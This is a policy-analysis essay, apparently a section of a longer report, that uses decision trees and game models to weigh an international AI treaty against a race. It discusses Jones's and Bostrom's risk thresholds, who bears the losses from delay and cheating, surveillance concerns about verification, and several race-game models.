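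In his slides *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, on a later paper by Jones, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questions the choice of γ. According to Lashkari, studies of how the value people place on their lives rises with income imply a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8. If γ is below 1, Jones's model would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a result that Jones finds unappealing. Those studies may be a weak guide here, because they concern small risks to individuals at ordinary incomes and may reveal little about risking everyone's life for wealth that nobody has ever had. Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the deaths of all individuals. Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones concedes that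 many people would disagree.

The bigger limitation for a treaty is that Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, whereas a treaty would normally postpone it. His formulas also work for a postponement. If waiting ten years would make AI completely safe and γ is 2, the largest risk worth accepting to avoid the wait is 1.6%, compared with 4.9% when the alternative is to give up AI forever. If AI would also halve mortality, the figures are 5.8% and 29%. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, added safety progress during a pause to Jones's model. He reported in August 2025 that his original code had an error and that the corrected results favor a pause in some cases.

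*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* measures the harm from delay by the value of the services customers lose. In its main policy, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips for that path instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the version with the smallest loss that stays within a monthly risk ceiling begins with 7.5 months of safety work, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years' services. If the research is only just productive enough for the policy to work, a version that uses all the spare chips for safety raises the loss to 13% and leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full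 speed.

Those numbers depend on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. To keep the final model's hazard under the ceiling of about 1% a month, researchers would have to cut it by a factor of about 57. At the assumed productivity, this would take at least 17 months even with every chip devoted to safety, and the scenario allows 30 months before a rival could catch up. At half that productivity, it would take at least 34 months, which is longer than the scenario allows. The paper does not convert lost services into percentage points of catastrophe risk, so a government would still have to decide how much of one to trade for the other.

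### Delay for people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, considering only the life expectancy of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence, if it went well, would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching immediately would then be better as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33% (1 − 40/60).

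The 97% figure also compares launching with never launching. Under Bostrom's assumptions, about 2.5% of people now alive would die during a year's delay, so if the risk of catastrophe were 20%, a year of safety work would have to reduce it by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. A ten-year delay would be hard to justify on this basis. Launching now at a 20% risk would give people an average of 1,120 more years of life, while waiting ten years for a perfectly safe launch would give them 1,099, because more than a fifth of them would die before the launch. But if people discount future years at 3% a year, a rate Bostrom also uses, waiting is slightly better, with an average of 26.5 discounted years compared with 26.0.

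In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years, but longer if the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the finished system, so he often favours developing it quickly and then pausing before deployment. By then, a rival might be close behind. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months, so even Bostrom's preferred schedule might require an agreement. But he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, for example if some parties to an international agreement cheated in secret, and he says that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy.

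Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, was appalled by Bostrom's argument. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. He argues that, at a minimum, a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and Bostrom does not discuss consent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter defending the paper did not claim that its standpoint was correct, only that it could be one part of a more plausible view. In another exchange about the paper, a commenter added that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries.

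Häggström's point about future generations lowers the acceptable risk, because counting them makes extinction much worse without changing the number of living people who die during a delay. The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept more. Adjusting the losses would not answer the consent objection, since someone can accept every number in Bostrom's paper and still deny that a laboratory or a government has the right to act on them.

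### Whether a one-point change means anything

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of ten or more, so it may seem pointless to argue about a single percentage point when the risk could be 2% or 20%.

An analyst can be unsure how large a risk is and still estimate fairly well how much a policy changes it. Bathroom scales that read five kilos too heavy will still show that someone has lost one kilo. Suppose an analyst estimates the risk under a race and under a treaty, with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 percentage points in each estimate. If the errors are unrelated, the typical error in the difference between the estimates is about 14 points, which is too large for a one-point effect to be detectable. If the errors have a correlation of 0.99, that error falls to about 1.4 points. Errors can be this closely related when the main uncertainty, such as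 how hard superintelligence is to control, affects both estimates equally.

The initial level of risk still matters when a policy removes a fraction of it. A treaty that cuts the risk by a quarter removes half a percentage point if the risk is 2% and five points if it is 20%. If the loss from delay is 3 and L is 100, the treaty is worth accepting only if it removes more than 3 points, so someone should accept it at the higher estimate but not at the lower one. Someone who gives the two estimates equal weight expects a reduction of 2.75 points and should narrowly reject it.

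Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), separates the size of the risk from the effectiveness of measures against it. American policymakers value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. In the paper's baseline, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy in this model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even though this lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67% and the model places no value on future generations.

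But this result depends heavily on the inputs. The best amount to spend falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the risk stays at 1% but spending is a fifth as effective. Across ten million simulations that varied the inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them. Jones assumed the range for effectiveness, so his simulations show how much it affects the result but are not evidence of how effective spending would be. It may also be impossible to choose safety spending separately from the pace of AI development. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect that pace, and a treaty that worked by slowing development is a clear example.

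The objection is strongest when nobody is sure whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. Suppose a treaty is equally likely to lower the chance of catastrophe by six percentage points or raise it by four. On average it lowers the chance by one point, and that reduction counts in the expected loss however wide the uncertainty. But if the chance of the bad result were 60% instead of 50%, the average benefit would be zero. A treaty could raise the risk if it collapsed and the race resumed in a more dangerous form. An advocate who claims a one-point improvement therefore needs evidence about how the treaty would work, which another estimate of the overall danger would not provide.

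### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The exchange rate stops being a useful guide if L is large enough. In the high-danger world with L at one million, cutting the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.002 percentage points would justify making rival dominance certain. Few people would accept that trade, but it follows from the same formula as the rate of 3.8.

Häggström recounts that Bostrom argued in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This holds only if at least 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, nearly all of them in the future. Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that the idea of politicians taking the claim literally made him extremely uneasy. He now has the same fear about Bostrom's calculation that counts only people alive today.

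Those who defend such reasoning point out that any cut-off for ignoring small probabilities is arbitrary, and that one can divide a large risk into parts that each fall below it. A hazard of 1% a month is only about 0.03% a day, but it adds up to about 45% over five years. Critics reply that no evidence can distinguish a one-in-a-hundred-million benefit from an equally small harm, so the decision ends up depending entirely on the size of the stakes. One solution is to cap how bad any outcome can be rated, much as Jones's ceiling on welfare limits the value of infinite wealth. The cap is itself a value judgement, and people who care greatly about future generations will set it high or reject it.

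The dispute matters less for the choice between a treaty and a race than for interventions that barely change the probability of catastrophe. In the two invented worlds, a kept agreement lowers that probability by 15 and 1.5 percentage points, neither of which is tiny. An analyst should check the model if a treaty appears worthwhile only because it lowers the chance of an astronomical loss by one in a million.

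## Losses that fall on different actors

The calculations so far take the viewpoint of the government that is ahead in AI. Another actor could accept all of that government's probabilities and still choose differently, because the same events would harm it to a different degree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists three dangers for the United States: losing the race, provoking a war that might turn nuclear, and letting superintelligence escape human control, in which case "all humanity loses". China would also lose if superintelligence escaped human control, but it would not lose if the United States lost the race.

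Delay would also hurt some actors more than others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that MIRI's proposed treaty would give up the American lead in AI, forgo useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Losing the lead would hurt only the United States and its allies, while patients everywhere would suffer from slower medical research.

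### Break-even points by actor

This table shows the high-danger calculation for different actors. The leader has a 30% chance of losing the race, so the follower has a 70% chance. The third country doesn't care who wins, so its D is zero. Here v is the chance that the actor's rival commits a decisive violation or, for the third country, that either power does.

| Actor | Race | Kept agreement | Violated agreement | Break-even v |
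|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, D = 30 | 27.2 | 8 | 42.2 | 56% |
| Leader, D = 90 | 41.6 | 8 | 80.6 | 46% |
| Follower, D = 30 | 36.8 | 8 | 42.2 | 84% |
| Third country, D = 0 | 20 | 8 | 23 | 80% |

The follower can tolerate the most cheating because it expects to lose the race anyway, so a violated agreement is only slightly worse for it. The third country loses nothing from dominance, and a violation mainly brings back the race's risk of catastrophe. But the third country is sensitive to delay, and its break-even point would fall to 33% if the loss from delay were 10 instead of 3. A country that would lose 30 whichever power won, and expected one of them to win, would accept an agreement with a v as high as 92%.

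In this world, a leader that fears dominance more accepts a lower chance of cheating. Raising D from 30 to 90 adds 14.4 to the expected loss from the race but 38.4 to the expected loss from a violated agreement. An official who cared only about dominance would break even at a cheating probability of qR/qV, or 37.5%, below which the agreement would lead to rival dominance less often than the race would.

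In the low-danger world, a leader with a D of 90 accepts an agreement only if v is below about 4%, and no value of D could raise that limit above about 6%. If the follower had a 95% chance of losing the race and would certainly be dominated after an American breach, it would accept a v of up to 86%. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree that AI is fairly safe and that the United States is well ahead, and still disagree about a treaty.

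So far the tree includes a loss for losing the race but no gain for winning it. If the leader in the high-danger world valued its own dominance at 20 units, and one side always won, its break-even point would fall from 56% to 26%. Aarne and Petrie find that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning may still prefer a treaty. By their formula, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, such a leader would join unless it valued winning at more than about 1.56 times the value of mutual compliance.

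The follower's break-even point of 84% also depends on the follower expecting to lose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes an American lead of about seven months and warns that the parties' incentives may be sensitive to the size of that lead. A critic of Plan A points out that China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and may not believe that lagging a few months in AI will be its downfall. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that this would weaken the case for expecting China to want a deal, but that if China caught up, the United States might want a deal more, since the side falling behind generally has more reason to want one. If China thought it had an even chance of winning, its break-even point would be 70%. If each side thought it had a 70% chance, both would have the leader's break-even point of 56%.

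### Better for the world, or acceptable to each government

An agreement that would be better for the world may not be acceptable to every government. Suppose only the follower might cheat, and it has a 70% chance of a decisive violation. After its own breach, the follower would still have a 20% chance of ending up dominated, which gives it an expected loss of 27.8 on that branch.

| Actor | Race | Agreement | Change in expected loss |
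|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 27.2 | 31.9 | +4.7 |
| Follower | 36.8 | 21.9 | −14.9 |
| Third country | 20.0 | 18.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 84.0 | 72.3 | −11.7 |

The leader would refuse the agreement even though it lowers the total loss, so the refusal would not be evidence that the agreement was bad for the world. Roussel and colleagues build their game model in response to critics who assume that a moratorium is against each state's interest. These critics treat self-interest as a necessary condition for a feasible policy. Their argument is therefore about what governments will do, and a policy that meets this condition can still be bad for everyone who had no part in the negotiations.

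Much of the improvement in the total arises because the follower can cheat and so has a better chance of escaping dominance. Few people would consider a benefit to cheaters a reason to recommend a treaty. An analyst who wants to know what is best for the world therefore has to decide whose losses to count and whether to count advantages gained by cheating.

### Ways of combining the losses

The least controversial test is whether every party gains. With v at 0.30, every actor in the first table does. The leader's expected loss falls from 27.2 to 18.3 (from 41.6 to 29.8 if D is 90), the follower's from 36.8 to 18.3, and the third country's from 20 to 12.5. The test doesn't require anyone to weigh an American loss against a Chinese one. But it uses the race as the baseline for every gain, as though each power were entitled to race, and it lets whoever is doing best in the race block a change.

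Requiring everyone's consent creates a similar problem. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that if everyone had to consent to the risks others impose on them, anyone could stop a neighbour from driving. People would block one another until nothing could happen. The rule would let third countries veto both the race and the treaty, so by itself it gives no basis for choosing between them.

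A weighted sum always gives an answer. With equal weights for the three actors in the last table, the agreement is better until v reaches 87%. Weighting by population, which gives third countries about four fifths of the total, raises that threshold to 91%. The weights make little difference because only the leader loses much from the follower's cheating. That concentration of losses also makes the method troubling, because a large enough benefit to others can justify almost any burden on one party.

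Hansson illustrates the problem with a gas leak at a chemical factory. The managers can send in a repairman who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 compared with 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. He also observes that expected values are a good guide to totals when many similar decisions average out, as with road deaths, but not for a nuclear war, which other outcomes would not average out. Other outcomes would not average out an AI catastrophe either.

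Giving priority to the worst-off protects the repairman. Applied to expected losses, this rule compares the follower's 36.8 in the race with the leader's expected loss under the agreement, and favours the agreement up to a v of 84%. But the rule lets whoever reports the largest loss decide. If the leader's D is 90, the leader is the worst off under both options and the limit drops to 46%, so a government would have reason to exaggerate its fear of dominance. States are also not the same as people, and the worst-off person might be a patient, in any country, who dies waiting for a treatment that advanced AI would have found.

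If the rule is based on the worst possible outcome instead of the expected loss, it ignores probabilities. A shared catastrophe is possible both in the race and under the agreement, so the rule would treat a 5% risk of catastrophe and a 20% risk as equally bad.

### Paying the reluctant party

When an agreement lowers the total loss but leaves someone worse off, the winners can compensate the loser. In the example with a 70% chance of cheating, the follower gains 14.9 and the leader loses 4.7, so a concession worth 6 units from the follower would leave both better off than in the race. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that the follower could offer concessions if the leader is reluctant. The concession would need to be hard to reverse, since the follower is also the one expected to cheat.

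Payments from the leader to the laggard have a different problem, which is that either state could break the deal. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model two states racing towards a transformative form of AI. A laggard that receives a lump sum to stay out can take the money and race anyway. Instalments fail too, because the leader can stop paying once it is too far ahead to catch, and the laggard foresees this and refuses the deal.

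Sharing technology can solve the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research of its own. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing. The bargain may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of their examples, both sides prefer the bargain when the laggard is two discoveries behind. The laggard would rather race if it were only one behind, and the leader would rather race if the laggard were three or more behind.

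The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar exchange, in which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. Stafford and Trager argue that this help influenced countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, but acknowledge the worry that it has also spread weapons technology. Sharing AI algorithms could likewise make the follower better at running a secret programme. Their bargain differs from a mutual halt because the leader keeps going and reaches transformative AI first. The bargain might reduce accidents along the way without making the final system any safer.

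Even in a mutual halt, the United States and China would have to settle who ends up ahead. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. A larger payment may not solve this, because the two sides are competing over relative position, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

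Another option is to make losing less terrible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could promise that whoever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Most parties would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. If such a promise cut the leader's D from 30 to 10, the leader's break-even point in the high-danger world would rise from 56% to 67%. But the winner would have no incentive to keep the promise once it had superintelligence, so the parties would need a way to bind themselves beforehand.

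### Those who have no vote

Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill live outside the United States and China. Hansson starts from the presumption that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. He proposes that this right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". A greater benefit to someone else is not enough to override it, but requiring a greater benefit to the person at risk would be too strict, because it would forbid most driving.

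He adds the word "equitable" to rule out a society in which an upper class lives safely while a lower class does the dangerous work. Such a system would work to the workers' advantage if it left them slightly better off than they would be outside society, but it would still be unfair. An unregulated race does badly by this standard. A farmer in Kenya bears the same risk of human extinction as a shareholder in an American AI company, but has no say in the matter and no assured share of the profits. A treaty that lowered the farmer's risk would be an improvement, but it could still leave the benefits of AI with the two powers that wrote it.

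Compensation also has to come before a catastrophe, since nobody would be left to receive it after human extinction. It could be a share of the benefits, access to safe AI systems or a vote on when to lift the limits.

MIRI's treaty would begin with an executive council of the United States and China, which could later add other states. Keeping the council small would make the treaty easier to change. Other countries would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure, and those that resisted might face sanctions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a related proposal in which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Such measures may be necessary to stop a third country from overtaking the signatories, but a government that signs to keep its access to trade is consenting under pressure.

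Third countries would also be dependent without a treaty. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, and urges other countries to build advanced AI together before their dependence deepens. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that the countries with the leading AI assets will increasingly set the terms for everyone else. A freeze might lock in this inequality or prevent it from growing, depending on whether other countries receive computing power in return for joining.

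Third countries may have a legal as well as a moral right to demand action. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to address the threat from AI, and that the precautionary principle requires them to act before the scientific evidence is conclusive. Even if the paper is right, the obligation would not settle whether this particular treaty was the right way to meet it, and it would be very hard to enforce against either superpower.

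Citizens of the winning country may also lose from a race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a system powerful enough to give a state military dominance would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home. A race makes this worse because the project has to move quickly and in secret, without public input. They conclude that an American victory would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to defend. An American who accepts this argument should count that loss in the futures where America wins, even though the government's own calculation leaves it out.

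Future generations cannot consent, bargain or receive payment, so someone else has to count their losses. If only extinction affected them, and counting their losses raised L from 100 to 1,000, the leader's break-even point in the high-danger world would rise from 56% to 91%. But lasting dominance would affect them too, and if D also grew tenfold, the break-even point would be only 64%. Counting future people's losses therefore supports an agreement much more strongly if a dominant state's power would eventually fade.

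### Could verification enable authoritarian control?

A government that can locate every AI chip and monitor its use could use that power for other purposes. MIRI admits that parts of its proposed treaty are open to authoritarian abuse, including centralised computing, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. It argues that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. To limit abuse, MIRI proposes narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. It notes that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

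The sharpest version of the objection concerns Plan A, which would monitor everyday use of AI models as well as their training. The critic who discussed this with Kokotajlo expects businesses, engineers and politicians to do most of their work with AI. Optical taps in data centres could then let a government read nearly everything. The plan promises "zero data retention", under which providers don't store users' conversations, but fully guarantees it for only 100,000 top-end chips or their equivalent worldwide. It allows up to 100 billion with no such protection. The critic also objects that the plan has elaborate means of stopping states from leaving the deal but nothing comparable to stop them from abandoning the privacy rules.

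Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they used it. He also conceded that the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private computing and without its ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the most intrusive version is not essential. But another participant in the discussion argued that for any plan of this kind there is a very similar one in which the governments carrying it out also keep the power for themselves, and that they would always prefer that one.

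*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's rules for chips with those for addictive medicines, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. By its rough estimate, the rules would move the chip industry from an average level of regulation to the most strictly regulated 5% of industries. It adds that OpenAI staff already review alarming conversations and debate whether to tell the police. The comparison with medicines is persuasive for registering chips and inspecting factories, but it does not address the worry about monitoring everyday use. The essay accepts that the open-weight ban is a real loss, and that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and drop the rest.

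In the tree, a loss of liberty counts in the same way as a loss from delay. If surveillance added 6 units of loss to the agreement and none to the race, the leader's break-even point in the high-danger world would fall from 56% to 39%. If the race brought the same loss of liberty, the break-even point would return to 56%. Proponents therefore need to show that the race would be at least as bad for liberty, or design the inspections to reveal less. An inspector who only has to establish whether chips are training a new model may not need to read anyone's conversations. Another participant in the Plan A discussion suggested that European governments might audit shared AI services jointly, and that their wish to keep secrets from one another might lead them to protect ordinary users too. The critic doubted that foreigners would get the same protection.

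## Game models of how racing raises the risk

The chance of catastrophe in a race, pR, has so far been a fixed input, but it depends partly on how much care the rivals take. Each rival decides how careful to be by guessing what the other will do. A game model lists the players, their options and each player's payoff from every combination of choices. Analysts then look for Nash equilibria, which are combinations where no player could do better by changing only its own choice, and some games have several of these.

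### Safety against speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, where each team can go faster by skimping on safety. Many later models of AI races build on this one.

An invented example with two equally skilled countries shows how racing raises the risk. A careful programme that wins has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a hasty one has a 20% chance. If both countries are equally careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a hasty country beats a careful one 80% of the time. Each country values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe win at something in between, which is lower the more hostile the countries are.

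Suppose each country values the other's safe win at 0.7. If its rival is careful, a country's expected payoff is 0.81 if it is careful too and 0.77 if it hurries, so it stays careful. If its rival hurries, its expected payoff is 0.64 if it is careful and 0.68 if it hurries, so it hurries too. The race therefore has two equilibria, even with the same technology and governments. Both countries are careful in one, with a 5% chance of disaster, and both hurry in the other, with a 20% chance.

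If the countries are more hostile and value each other's safe win at only 0.5, haste is the better choice even against a careful rival, so the safer equilibrium disappears. It also disappears at 0.7 if there are five equally skilled countries instead of two, because a careful country then has only a one-in-five chance of winning. *Racing to the Precipice* likewise finds that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. In the example, if haste won only 60% of the time, two countries would remain careful even if they valued each other's safe win at 0.5.

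Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. One likely reason is that a team that knows it is slightly behind can tell how much safety it must give up to get ahead. Inspectors who disclosed each side's progress could therefore make a later race more dangerous, even if they prevented cheating while the agreement lasted.

But more information can also help. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), list *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) among studies of how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. Roussel and colleagues also cite the 2024 paper to support the claims that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level and that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner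 gains less.

The claim about level rivals is open to dispute. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a close race can be either safer or more dangerous than an uneven one. A laggard with little chance of winning gives up. A capable and very hostile laggard cuts corners on safety because it cannot win otherwise, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. Greater enmity only raises the risk in their model. Better safety techniques can also raise it, because states may respond by deploying bolder versions of the technology, but past a certain level of safety, further improvements always help.

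### Which game are the rivals playing?

People who think a race is unavoidable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both betrayed. In the AI version, each country would race even if it were sure that its rival would not.

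Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back if its rival does and races only if it expects its rival to race. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher writing as ikaxas argues that the type of game depends on the chance of catastrophe. The table shows one country's payoffs under each view. The last two columns apply the post's formulas to an example in which the payoff is 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for a catastrophe.

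| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | −4.5 | −18 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | −14 | −26 |
| Best reply to a rival that holds back | Race | Hold back | Race | Hold back |

In all four columns, a country's best reply to a rival that races is to race too. The views differ only on what it should do if its rival holds back.

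Katzke and Futerman start from their opponents' main premise, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A machine able to overwhelm a superpower's forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and rivals would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. They therefore rank building it alone as worse for a country than nobody building it. (This ranking follows their text; their printed table swaps the payoffs for racing alone and holding back alone.) With their illustrative payoffs, a country should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will. This low threshold shows why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

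Game models also explain why a state might race despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it. An agreement would change their decision if it brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

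In the LessWrong post, the game changes form when the expected gain from winning equals the expected loss from catastrophe. This happens when the chance of catastrophe is W/(W + |D|), where W is the value of winning and D is the payoff from catastrophe. The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI treaties, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". A threshold that high is right only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than winning would be good. A commenter suggested that some leaders might value winning that highly, since superintelligence could let them live almost indefinitely.

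The formula does not include how bad losing would be, and the post concludes that fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the size of the loss does affect how much a country must trust its rival before it holds back. In the 20% column, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival races is below 56%. If the loss were 30 instead of 10, that limit would fall to 38%. Ash's worry is therefore still serious, because two countries that both prefer a mutual halt may be too afraid of being left behind to start one.

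Abraham and colleagues, who work at the American research organisation RAND, reach a different condition. In their model, the country that develops human-level AI first gets A and the other gets B. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still has some chance x of being first, and if either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

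If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, the left side is 24. If c is below 24, each country races whatever its rival does, and if c is above 24, each holds back as long as its rival also holds back.

In the RAND model, the loss from coming second matters because AI arrives whatever the countries choose. They can only agree to develop it more carefully, and a country that complies may still lose. In the LessWrong post, nothing happens if neither side builds AI. The RAND model therefore suits an agreement to slow down and take precautions, while the post suits a ban. All else being equal, a ban gives countries less reason to cheat out of fear, because no country can come second if none is building AI.

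The RAND model also assumes that the full harm c applies as soon as one country accelerates, so a second racer adds no danger. This is why a country always does best to race if its rival is racing. If the second racer added more than 24 units of harm in the example, a country would do better to hold back even after its rival had started. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that dropping this assumption could change the game.

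In another version of their model, the countries choose repeatedly between restraint and acceleration until AI arrives, and earn something from their existing systems in the meantime. Suppose c is 20, which leaves a net temptation to race of 4. If AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable if it earns at least 0.44 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn at least 4 more. Agreements are therefore harder to sustain as AI's arrival seems to get closer. It is doubtful that restraint would earn more at all, because a country that accelerated would have better products to sell.

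### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues let the leader and the laggard each choose between racing and pausing. Four variables determine the result:

- the capability gap, Δ, which is the leader's advantage;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, in units of the value of a safe win;
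- the uncertainty, σ, which reduces the effect of a given gap on who wins.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses and wins never causes one. If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). When σ is 0.1, this factor is about 4.5, which raises a 50% chance of winning to 82%.

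Each state has two thresholds. With r as the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a state pauses alongside a pausing rival if:

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))r/0.15 − 1

It pauses even while its rival races if:

C ≥ 0.85W(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)r/0.15 − 1

The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". The table gives the values of C that produce each world when W is 1 and σ is 0.1, for three sizes of lead.

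| World and its stable outcomes | Leader has a 50% chance | Leader has a 70% chance | Leader has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | Below 1.6 | Below 2.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust: both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.6 to 4.9 | None |
| Subversion: leader pauses, laggard races | None | None | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 4.9 | Above 3.7 |

Subversion appears when the lead is large. The leader is so likely to win anyway that it can act safely, while the laggard sees recklessness as its only chance. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a race is the only stable outcome over a wider range of C when the leader has a 70% chance of winning than when the sides are level. Parity widens the range in which a race can persist once it has begun. This complicates their claim that Preemption dominates when the rivals are nearly level.

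The high-danger world from the earlier calculations is close to one of these boundaries. If winning is worth no more than avoiding the rival's dominance, C equals L/D − 1, which is 2.3 when L is 100 and D is 30. The leader in that world has a 70% chance of winning, so C falls just inside Preemption. Both sides would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but the laggard would do slightly better by racing while the leader paused (0.33 compared with 0.30). One side can therefore have a reason to cheat even when an agreement gives both a much lower expected loss than a race. This assumes that the leader never notices the cheating and responds, so even a modest chance of detection might reverse the result.

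A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes a pause easier. When the sides are level, lowering the prize W to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9, and raising σ to 0.2 instead reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2. σ measures how far luck decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues interpret it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in the model somebody always builds it, because the two states' chances of winning add up to one even when both pause. The model's "moratorium" is therefore closer to perfectly safe development than to a ban.

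The model also uses the 15% figure for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If the figure were 30%, the thresholds for level rivals would be 0.6 and 21. States would pause together more readily, but hardly any state would pause alone, because its rival would get so far ahead. At 5%, the thresholds would be 2.9 and 5.2. A race might be dangerous without being much faster, but the model cannot represent that case unless it uses separate figures for danger and speed.

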